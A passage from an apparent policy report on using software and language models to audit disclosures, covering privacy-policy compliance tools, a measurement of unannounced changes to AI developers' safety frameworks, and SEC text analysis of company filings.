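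Harkous and colleagues also used Polisis to audit manual reviews by the certification company TRUSTe, which the browser extension Disconnect used to assign coloured icons to sites. Most sites had a yellow icon for advertising, which meant that they used data in unexpected ways but let users opt out. Polisis gave most of the same sites red icons when its rule required every passage about advertising to offer a choice. Its results came close to TRUSTe's only under a very lenient rule, which accepted an opt-out anywhere in the policy, even one unrelated to advertising. The researchers suspect that TRUSTe was too permissive, though TRUSTe and Polisis may have analysed different versions of some policies. The choice of rule changed the results far more than the software's errors did.

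Language models removed the need to train a classifier for each task. In *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies*, Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025) turned two articles of the GDPR into 21 requirements and had models mark the exact words that met each one, then review and correct their own marks. They collected 703,791 app policies and labelled 200 by hand to compare eight models. Some of the requirements are conditional. For example, a company must mention the right to withdraw consent only if it relies on consent. The EU's Code of Practice for AI also has conditional requirements.

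*Let's Measure the Elephant in the Room* (2025) describes a system in which a language model extracts a company's practices from its policy, and fixed logical rules then compare them with a user's preferences. The model extracted practices about as accurately as human annotators did. A regulator might prefer this design because an official can inspect the rules and trace how they led to a result.

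The most direct comparison of old and new methods is *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which tested six older tools, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok and WhatsApp. The language models matched or beat the tools on nearly every task, including checks against privacy law. The study also compared the models' labels with the human labels in OPP-115. Average precision was 82% and recall 71% for data that a company collects itself, and 91% and 71% for data shared with third parties. The models missed nearly three in ten of the human labels, although some of these misses may be reasonable disagreements. OPP-115 has been public since 2016, so its labels may have been in the models' training data.

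The same study also gives reason for caution about published accuracy figures. *PolicyLint* (2019), a tool that detects contradictions within a policy, had reported them in the policies of 14.2% of 11,430 apps. On the ten policies that Aryal and colleagues used, it reported five contradictions, all in Shein's policy and all false. Ten policies are too few to discredit the earlier result, but a tool that worked on policies from 2019 may not work on current ones.

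### Comparing policies with what apps do

The most important step was to use evidence beyond the policy itself. An app's code and internet traffic show what data it uses, so researchers could look for practices the policy left out.

*MAPS* (Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, 2019) compared the code of 1,035,853 free Android apps with their privacy policies, nearly all in about six weeks in spring 2018. The software downloaded each app and searched its code for commands that access data such as location or device identifiers. Classifiers trained on policies labelled by legal experts then checked whether the app's policy disclosed the practice. If it didn't, the software recorded a "potential compliance issue".

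About half of the apps (49.1%) had no link to a privacy policy, and the average app had 2.89 potential issues. Of all the apps, 15.3% accessed location data and 12.1% had at least one potential location issue, so about four in five apps that used location apparently failed to disclose some of that use. Newer apps were more likely to have a policy but also had more potential issues, because they used more kinds of data.

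The error rates varied widely. On a test set of 100 apps, MAPS detected undisclosed access to device identifiers by third parties, such as advertising companies, with 96% precision and 86% recall. For third-party access to phone numbers, precision was 29% and recall 67%, though the test set contained only three real cases. Some false alarms came from code that an app contained but never ran.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) avoided that problem by using records of what apps sent while running. The researchers' tool, PoliCheck, compared 45,603 data flows from 13,796 Android apps with the apps' policies. Each flow consisted of a type of data and the company that received it, and PoliCheck sorted the flows into five categories. The researchers then checked a sample by hand.

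| Disclosure | Meaning | Data flows | Share | Correct in hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | The policy names the data and the recipient | 223 | 0.5% | 86 of 90, with vague |
| **Vague** | The policy covers the flow only in broad terms, such as "third parties" | 25,578 | 56.1% | 86 of 90, with clear |
| **Omitted** | No statement covers the flow | 14,409 | 31.6% | 18 of 25 |
| **Incorrect** | The policy denies the flow | 1,930 | 4.2% | 35 of 38 |
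| **Ambiguous** | The policy contradicts itself | 3,463 | 7.6% | Not checked |

The privacy policies of 42.4% of the apps omitted or incorrectly described at least one data flow. In one incorrect disclosure, the policy for the children's game Furby BOOM! ruled out sending device IDs to anyone, but the game sent one to the games company Unity.

PoliCheck's overall precision was 90.8%, but it was much less reliable on omissions, where 7 of the 25 flags were wrong, usually because the policy spread the disclosure over several sentences or sections. The hand check excluded 27 flows that the reviewers couldn't classify with confidence, and Andow and colleagues didn't measure recall. The 42.4% figure could be too high because of false omissions, or too low because the test runs didn't trigger everything the apps can do.

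Matching the recipient as well as the data made a large difference. Many policies say that the company collects device identifiers but not that advertisers also receive them. A tool that ignored both the recipient and negative statements would have wrongly accepted at least one flow to a third party in 38.4% of the apps. PurPliance (Bui, 2021) also compares the purposes for which apps use data, and it found mismatches in 69.66% of about 23,100 apps. The samples differ, but a stricter definition of a match will generally produce more mismatches, so a discrepancy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how a match was defined.

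### Two decades of changing policies

Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, built a collection of 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites. They started with every site that ranked among the 100,000 most popular at any point between 2009 and 2019. Their software searched the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, for one copy of each site's policy from each six-month period. A classifier removed pages that weren't privacy policies, with 97.9% precision and 94.2% recall.

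The software often found no link to a policy on an archived home page. To see whether it was overlooking links, the researchers checked 100 such pages by hand and found a link on only four. An AI regulator could similarly have someone check a random sample of the items that its software marks as missing.

Policies became longer and harder to read. The median length rose from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, a 74% increase, although the paper calls it a doubling. The GDPR prompted the most widespread changes of the decade. In the first half of 2018, policies that used its vocabulary grew by an average of 136 lines, compared with 15 for other policies. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which covers 1996 to 2021, also found that readability fell, particularly around the introduction of new privacy laws.

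Privacy policies grew longer without necessarily becoming more definite. "May include" and "may collect" were among the phrases that spread most, and Amos and colleagues take this as a sign that policies may be getting more ambiguous. As the New York and Illinois laws take effect, safety frameworks could change in the same way. A regulator that wants to know whether a new law has improved disclosure should therefore count specific commitments rather than pages.

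The study also found large gaps between policies and practice. Earlier research had detected web beacons, invisible images that track visitors, on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites, but only 25.8% of policies in 2019 mentioned them. The comparison is rough because the policies also came from less popular sites. Some sites may also have disclosed the beacons elsewhere, since one in five linked to another privacy policy. Xu and colleagues similarly found that linked documents filled many gaps in AI model cards.

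### What regulators did with the tools

Zimmeck and colleagues tried MAPS with several regulatory agencies. The best-documented pilot was with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a law on children's online privacy. The researchers and the FTC used the software to pick out nine popular apps whose developers had told Google that they complied with that law. MAPS flagged 60 data practices in these apps. A manual check confirmed 47, rejected 10 and left 3 unresolved. Legal experts also read the policies and agreed with the software's interpretation. One policy was a single line stating that the app collected no personal information, but third-party code in the app accessed cookies and device identifiers.

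Even the confirmed practices weren't enough for a case under the children's privacy law, because MAPS showed only that an app accessed data, and a violation requires evidence that the data left the device. Zimmeck and colleagues suggested using MAPS to choose a few apps and then recording what those apps send, which takes much more computing power.

Published accounts of the pilot mention no investigation, settlement or fine that resulted from it. One may have followed without publicity, but the record shows only that regulators found the software worth trying as a way to choose targets. Legal power wasn't the obstacle, since the FTC had already acted against the social network Path, whose policy listed some of the data its app collected but left out users' contacts.

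### What carries over to frontier AI

The pilot's division of labour suits AI regulators well, although investigators reviewing a safety framework might get their evidence from a formal request for information instead of a test on a phone.

PoliCheck's lesson about recipients also applies to safety documents, which often involve several parties. If a developer writes "we test our models for cyber risks", software shouldn't count this as a disclosure of outside testing. Each answer should record who does the testing.

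It is less clear whether regulators should ask for longer filings because machines can read them. *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies* (2024) argues that the law should require complete privacy policies even if people find them harder to read, since software can summarise them or answer questions about them. The argument is stronger for a regulator than for consumers, because the regulator can pay for good software and for staff to check its answers. But a disclosure scattered across a long document is harder for those staff to check, too.

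The largest difference is that outsiders can observe less of what an AI developer does. Anyone can download an app, run it and record its traffic without the company's help. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model, but they can't see how the developer protects the model's weights, uses unreleased models or decides whether a risk is acceptable. Most of a safety framework concerns such internal practices, so a regulator usually can't check it by direct observation, the step that made the privacy research so informative.

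There are millions of privacy policies but only about a dozen frontier safety frameworks, too few to fill the 50-document test set that Harkous and colleagues used. However, the small number lets officials check every result. Asking the 25 questions derived from California's law about 12 frameworks would produce 300 answers. If one in ten were wrong, a small team could find the 30 errors by reading everything.

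Even a few companies can make enough revisions to create a lot of work for reviewers. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) followed the privacy policies of 11 AI developers and found 3,463 sentence-level edits between consecutive versions. The developers often made these edits when they launched products, which is also when a regulator is likely to have new model documentation to read.

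## Finding what changed between versions of a safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer changes its legal duties when it revises its framework. Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. An official who reads only the latest version won't notice that the developer dropped a commitment two versions earlier.

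Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't define "material modification". Signatories of the EU's Code must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither regime requires a list of the commitments that changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) set out to measure the effects of this gap.

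### Why comparing the text is not enough

Any word processor can compare two documents and mark every insertion and deletion. The result, called a *redline*, is complete, but it marks a corrected date the same way as a deleted safeguard. The redline Anthropic published with version 3.1 of its policy contains 15 marked passages. Zhu found that six were editorial, such as the new version number, and that the other nine made five *material changes*, meaning changes to what the developer has committed to do. Anthropic had weakened four commitments and added one. For two of the five changes, Anthropic published no statement of whether the policy had become stricter or looser.

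The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In March 2025 Meta deleted a few words, including "match or", from its framework's statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. When a developer reorganises its whole policy, as Anthropic did for version 3.0, a redline marks most of the document, and the reader still has to work out which new passage, if any, replaces each old one.

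### From two documents to a list of changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of the 12 developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Seven had at least two numbered or dated versions. The procedure for comparing them has five steps:

1. Collect every version. Zhu established which versions existed from developers' own pages and the Internet Archive, and stored each file with its hash. Three known versions could not be found.
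2. Split the older version into commitments of any strength, from "must" to "may". A statement of current practice, such as "we test every model", counts as a full commitment.
3. Match each commitment to the passage in the newer version that covers the same subject, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. Then search the newer version for commitments that have no predecessor.
4. Give each commitment one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.
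5. Look for each material change in the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the developer is bound, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. The four grades of strength, from strongest to weakest, are "will", "aim to", "may" and "recommend". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the developer had guaranteed to cover that item, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not. A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

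The fifth step sorts material changes by what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone:

- A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog, for instance, records that its measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence".
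- It is silent if the account doesn't identify it at all. OpenAI dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access", leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog covers this.

### The silent revision rate

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, depending on whether partly announced changes count as silent:

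strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is (27 + 31) / 86, or 0.67. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 27 / 86, or 0.31.

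Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. xAI made four of the revisions and published no account of any of them, so those four have no rate. The table shows the other eight.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0** | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
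| **Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0** | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| **OpenAI beta to 2** | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| **Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0** | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| **Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1** | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| **Meta 1.1 to 2** | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| **Microsoft 1 to February 2026** | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
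| **Naver 2024 to 2.0** | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, 252 of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). On the lenient reading, 118 were silent, or 30% (26% to 35%). For about a third of all material changes, then, the developer pointed to roughly the right part of the framework but did not say what had changed there.

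These rates depend on how finely the reader divides the text. If a developer rewrites a paragraph containing three commitments and describes the rewrite in one vague line, a reader could count one poorly explained change or three. When Zhu counted by section instead of by commitment, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. An agency that wants to compare developers should first decide which unit to count.

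A longer account isn't necessarily more informative. Zhu counted more than 14,000 words but only three separate items in Anthropic's account of version 3.0. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to fall as the number of items rose (rank correlation −0.58) and was less closely related to length (−0.24). Zhu takes this as a sign that itemising helps, but eight revisions are very few, and two of them don't fit this pattern. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six items in about 300 words, for 21 and 27 material changes respectively, yet they had the highest and lowest strict rates in the table, so the content of the items evidently matters more than their number.

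### Most changes to existing commitments weakened them

The twelve revisions made 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out. These figures count 54 mixed changes as weakened, but the overall share is still 70% without them.

However, the 75% leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If these are counted, about 48% of the changes weakened a framework. An official who quotes the 75% should therefore explain what it is a percentage of. The lower figure isn't more correct, though, because a new duty to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost duty to pause. Not every revision loosens a framework. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments.

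Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the areas where they had weakened commitments about as often as those where they had strengthened them, but they were less likely to make clear that they had weakened anything.

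The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022 from a test that treats every change as independent, but changes within one revision aren't, because the same people usually write about all of them at once. Zhu warns elsewhere in the study that this kind of test overstates precision. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, at least seven of eight would lean the same way about 7% of the time. Several revisions also contained only two to four strengthenings, so a single change could shift their rates a lot. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about the new features.

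### What the language model did and how reliable it was

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, did the first round of coding. Zhu gave it a codebook of rules, both versions of each framework, a list of sentences that might be commitments, and the developer's account. For each commitment, the model proposed codes, quoted both versions, explained its reasoning and rated its confidence. Zhu checked all 2,130 quoted fields against the documents, which confirmed that the quotations were real but didn't test whether the codes were right.

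Three repeat runs gave almost identical judgements on whether a change was material (alpha of 0.92 to 0.94) and on the outcome (0.90 to 0.91). They were less consistent on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent (0.76 to 0.80).

The runs also classed far more changes as partly announced than Zhu had, who had already reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments individually. Zhu reread all 249 commitments on which any run disagreed, had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and then settled the remaining differences. This second review changed 19 codes for materiality, 43 for outcome and 125 for announcement. Of those 125, 84 went from silent to partly announced.

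This lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. An official can therefore reasonably rely on the finding that developers fail to identify most changes clearly, but the number of changes they don't mention at all depends heavily on what the coder counts as a mention.

One dropped commitment shows how hard it is to decide whether a change was announced. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy stated that in certain circumstances "we will delete model weights", and version 3.0 has no such commitment. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" but did not mention deletion. Zhu first coded the change as partly announced and later as announced, because the announcement covered a whole class of commitments and made the direction of change clear. That coding is defensible under the codebook, but someone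 who read only the announcement would not learn that this commitment was gone.

Two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of fifty commitments. They closely matched the final codes on materiality and outcome, but their agreement on announcement was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the result and settled every dispute. The checks therefore show that the rules can be applied consistently, but not that they give the right answer. All the other coders were Claude models, and models from one family may share the same mistakes. Anthropic's two revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes in the table, so its models were judging their maker's policy in about two cases out of five. They showed no obvious leniency, as Anthropic's revisions had some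 of the highest shares of changes coded as weakening, but a run with another company's model would have been a better test.

Based on this evidence, an agency could let a model split, match and code the commitments, then have officials decide whether the developer announced each change. Two yes-or-no questions might also work better than a three-way choice: whether the developer's account identifies the commitment, and whether it makes the direction of the change clear.

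### Comparisons made by people

Expert readings are a partial check on the automated coding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the new policy with the old one for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. They picked out a handful of changes:

- Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable.
- Protection of model weights against theft by states is now a recommendation to the whole industry, where before it was a future requirement for Anthropic.
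- The policy specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, where the old one looked two levels ahead.
- A single, higher threshold for automated AI research replaces two.
- Radiological and nuclear risks have gone, as have references to cyber operations, and the policy gives no explanation.

The last item fits Zhu's results. One of the 27 silent changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the old policy had placed cyber operations under "active assessment".

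Williams and Freund also identify the pause as what mattered most among the 86 changes. The silent revision rate can't show this because it gives every commitment equal weight. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. The old commitments were therefore weaker than their wording suggested, and comparing them one at a time could overstate what Anthropic gave up. A model that codes commitments should receive any general exceptions with each commitment.

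Stelling and colleagues, who scored 12 frameworks, also compared versions for the two developers that revised theirs during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify". In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also changed a commitment that safety cases "will be updated" to one that they "may be updated if deemed necessary", and for the first time let risk relative to competitors influence deployment decisions.

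These examples are accurate but selective, because Stelling and colleagues were looking for changes that had lowered scores. In the same xAI revision, Zhu counted 17 commitments weakened or removed, 10 strengthened and 7 added. For Google DeepMind, the counts were 17, 7 and 8. Google DeepMind did publish an announcement, but on the strict reading it identified none of the 17 weakened or removed commitments. For instance, one threshold had been defined as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revision dropped the 2x example and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with unspecified "historical rates", but the announcement described the definitions as "sharpened".

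### Replaced files and missing versions

Developers sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file but kept its label. Eight of the new files made no material changes, only corrections to things like links and spelling. The ninth, Meta's file of March 2025, narrowed the framework's scope and changed the trigger for withholding a model from a "catastrophic outcome" to a "threat scenario". Two people citing version 1.1 of Meta's framework could therefore be describing different commitments. A simple script can catch such replacements by downloading every framework daily and comparing hashes, and a language model then needs to read only the files that have changed.

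The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already monitors AI companies' policy documents in this way. Its Watchtower logs edits, including ones the companies didn't announce. For example, the nonprofit noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website several voluntary commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Watchtower doesn't publish a rate or test whether different readers would classify an edit alike, so it is more useful for leads than for statistics. A regulator could use it to check whether its own monitoring has missed anything.

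Monitoring has to start early because some versions disappear. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the hosting site by the time Zhu collected the documents. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories to "better align with our evolving threat models". Without the earlier text, outsiders can't tell whether the thresholds went up or down.

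This gap matters more than its size suggests because Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy, which nearly all the published comparisons cover, is voluntary. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, Gallagher says the compliance document is much thinner and sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. A regulator should trace both documents, because a commitment that moves from the legal document to the voluntary one loses its legal force, even if its wording stays the same.

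### Why developers revise their frameworks

When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy. First, it had found its capability thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies, including a laboratory trial, hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would require, and Anthropic didn't want to solve that problem by defining them so loosely that it could easily comply.

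Anthropic replaced the old commitments with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the industry. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive after studying it closely. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. But they believe that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that competitors will weaken their own frameworks without adding similar reports. Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the new reports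 and roadmap but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

Regulation can also lead a developer to weaken its framework, by giving it a reason to replace a stricter voluntary practice with the legal minimum. Microsoft said it moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions to "align with regulatory obligations", and twelve months is the longest interval the EU's Code allows.

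An official can assess these reasons only after learning what the developer changed. Comparing the texts shows what changed, but not whether any of the reasons is good. Some revisions correct badly designed commitments, and a framework that never changed would soon be out of date.

### Should developers have to list each change?

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A developer can give an excellent justification for revising a framework while leaving out dozens of the changes. The existing duty to justify changes also doesn't seem to have reduced silence about them so far. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, though these groups are too small to show the law's effect.

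Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. It has published redlines for five revisions, though not for version 3.0, which had the most material changes of any version Zhu traced. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing each update by the date it takes effect and recording the differences in a changelog. Anthropic's clearest and most useful record of changes covers the Roadmap, whose non-binding goals have the least force of any part of its plans. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps each former goal in its original wording, with the date Anthropic set it and what became of it. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal on finding ways around its own safeguards, with a deadline of January 2027, and removed it from the Roadmap in October after completing it.

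A duty to list changes would have drawbacks. Developers would decide which changes were material, and might leave out the awkward ones or bury them among hundreds of trivial edits. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but the duty also requires developers to give the direction of each change, and the redline for version 3.1 didn't do that for two of its five changes. The duty could also discourage specific commitments. A developer that promises to test a model after every fourfold increase in computing power would have to report any change to that number, but might never have anything to report if it promised only to test "as appropriate".

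The AI Office could run the comparison itself without a new law, because it receives every update from the Code's signatories, with a changelog. It could then send a draft list of changes to the developer, who would confirm or correct the direction of each. This would add a check that Zhu's study lacked, by people who know what the revision was meant to do, although they also have an interest in how it looks.

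## What text analysis of company filings teaches

Public companies in the United States file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the SEC. Researchers, investors and the SEC have long used software to analyze these reports. Their experience covers what small changes in wording reveal and how companies write once they know that software will analyze their filings. The privacy research barely touches either subject.

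### A word list from the wrong field

The simplest way to measure the tone of a report is to count its negative words. Finance researchers used to take those words mainly from the Harvard dictionary, a list developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability*, checked the list against 50,115 annual reports (10-Ks) from 1994 to 2008. Of the words it counted as negative, 73.8% were words that aren't usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "liability" and "vice", which in a 10-K often refers to a vice-president.

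Some of these errors could produce false findings. "Mine" and "cancer" tend to identify a company's industry, so a researcher might conclude that negative wording predicts poor returns when the word count had only picked out mining companies. Loughran and McDonald also left out tables and exhibits, partly because a standard certificate signed by chief executives contains the words "untrue", "omit" and "fraud".

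They then built their own list of 2,337 negative words, including "misstatement" and "felony", which the Harvard list lacked. Reports that used more words from the new list tended to be followed by lower share returns in the first days after filing. The Harvard list showed no such pattern.

A tone measure from finance would fail in the same way on a safety framework, where "attack", "weapon" and "catastrophic" name the subject. The most thorough framework might score as the most alarming. A language model is less likely to make this mistake because it reads words in context, but it can still give a term the meaning it has in another field. For example, it might apply the shareholder test from securities law to "material modification" in SB 53, unless the prompt includes the agency's own definition.

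Word lists also go out of date. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that Loughran and McDonald's negative words became less negative over time in annual reports. An AI regulator should expect the same of its own list of warning phrases and retest the list as developers' vocabulary changes.

### Small changes that investors missed

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) looked at changes instead of tone. It compared each quarterly and annual report with the one the same company filed a year earlier, and scored how similar the two texts were. One score is the share of the reports' different words that appear in both. If they use 5,000 different words between them and 4,500 appear in both, the score is 0.9.

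An investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed their reports least, and bet against those that had changed them most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict, or over 22% a year. That is the best result among several versions of the strategy, so it overstates the typical gain. Changes in annual reports also predicted earnings, profitability, later news about the company and bankruptcy.

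Share prices didn't react when the changed reports came out, which Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that investors weren't paying attention. The changes are probably informative because companies reuse most of last year's text, so a new sentence usually has a cause, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer. Someone who reads only the latest report sees nothing unusual, and finding the changes by hand means reading two long reports side by side.

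A similarity score measures how much a company changed a document, but not what it changed or whether the change was bad. It also misses short edits that matter, like the few words Meta deleted from the scope of its safety framework. With only a dozen frameworks, officials can read every revision themselves. The method is better suited to California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, which will probably repeat much of their text from one quarter to the next. If a new paragraph appeared in a developer's fifth summary, officials would have reason to call the developer about it.

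Language models can make the comparison more selective. In *Uncovering Information*, Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2023) trained separate models for each company and date to represent what investors already believed, and used them to flag sentences that came as a surprise. Each model's training data stopped at a fixed date, so it couldn't have learned what happened next. A regulator that tests a current model on old filings lacks that protection. The model may seem to spot a warning sign in a 2025 system card because it has read about the incident that followed.

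### How the SEC chooses what people examine

*The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017), a speech by the SEC's acting chief economist, is the fullest first-hand account of the agency's text analysis before it had generative AI tools. Bauguess is unusually frank about what went wrong.

In an early test, staff checked whether counting companies' mentions of credit default swaps, the contracts that spread losses through the banking system in 2008, would have given warning of the crisis. Three banks first mentioned the contracts in 1998, and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004, but the big increase came in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. Even an earlier increase would have helped only someone who already knew to count that term.

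The staff therefore moved to *topic models*, which find the themes in a set of documents by grouping words that tend to occur together, without anyone specifying the themes in advance. SEC researchers found that companies facing enforcement over their financial reporting had written less than others on a theme related to discussing their performance. An AI regulator could similarly look for subjects that most developers discuss but one avoids.

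The SEC used software to find unusual filings by investment advisers, using topic models and counts of negative financial words. A second program then combined those results with the outcomes of past examinations to predict which advisers carried particular risks. In tests on past data, the programs were five times better than random at identifying language that could merit a referral to enforcement.

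How useful this is depends on how common such language is. Suppose 2% of filings deserve a referral. Of 100 filings chosen at random, two would deserve one. Of 100 chosen by a program five times better, ten would, and the other 90 would be false alarms. Bauguess acknowledged that the programs produced false positives, often because the apparent risk had an innocent explanation, but he gave neither their rate nor the number of cases the programs missed.

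Missed cases are especially hard to count because, as he put it, fraud is something "you don't see" until someone finds it. The second program learned from past examinations, so its examples of misconduct were limited to what examiners had detected at the firms they chose to visit. If examiners had always overlooked some kind of fraud, the program would probably overlook it too.

The SEC used the results to decide which firms to examine first. Staff who knew about the false alarms reviewed the output, and an enforcement case still needed separate evidence, such as documents or testimony.

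### Companies change their writing when machines read it

After Loughran and McDonald published their word list, investors could measure tone better, but companies could also see which words to avoid. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used the list's publication as a natural experiment.

"How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening" first used the SEC's logs of who downloaded each filing to estimate which companies had many machine readers. A visitor counted as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and five of the ten heaviest downloaders were well-known quantitative hedge funds. The main analysis covered 324,607 annual and quarterly reports.

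Companies whose filings had more machine downloads made them easier for software to process, for example by formatting tables clearly. They also changed their wording. Until 2011, the use of listed negative words relative to those on the Harvard list followed parallel trends at companies with many and few machine downloads. After that, it fell faster at companies with many. For each standard deviation more in machine downloads, the additional drop was about 0.1 listed words per 100, which Cao and colleagues put at about 5% of the average of 1.63.

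Use of negative words on the Harvard list didn't fall in the same way, and by one estimate it rose slightly, so companies may have swapped listed words for unlisted synonyms. Quartz describes a Canadian insurer whose staff did this, using IBM's Watson software to check their drafts. The words whose use fell most across all companies included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined", which became 10% to 35% less frequent. Companies also had fewer bad events to report as the financial crisis receded, but the main result held when the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

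An effect of 5% is small for any one report. But the listed words also became less useful for predicting returns after 2011, which is what one would expect if companies were learning to avoid them. (Investors' own trading on a published signal often has the same result.)

The reduction was smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements could restrain developers in a similar way, but it would do little about flattering statements that are true.

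Companies kept adapting as the software improved. In 2018, Google released BERT, an early language model that evaluates whole sentences. Over the following year, companies whose investors had more AI expertise made larger cuts than other companies in the share of sentences that BERT rated negative.

### Writing for language models

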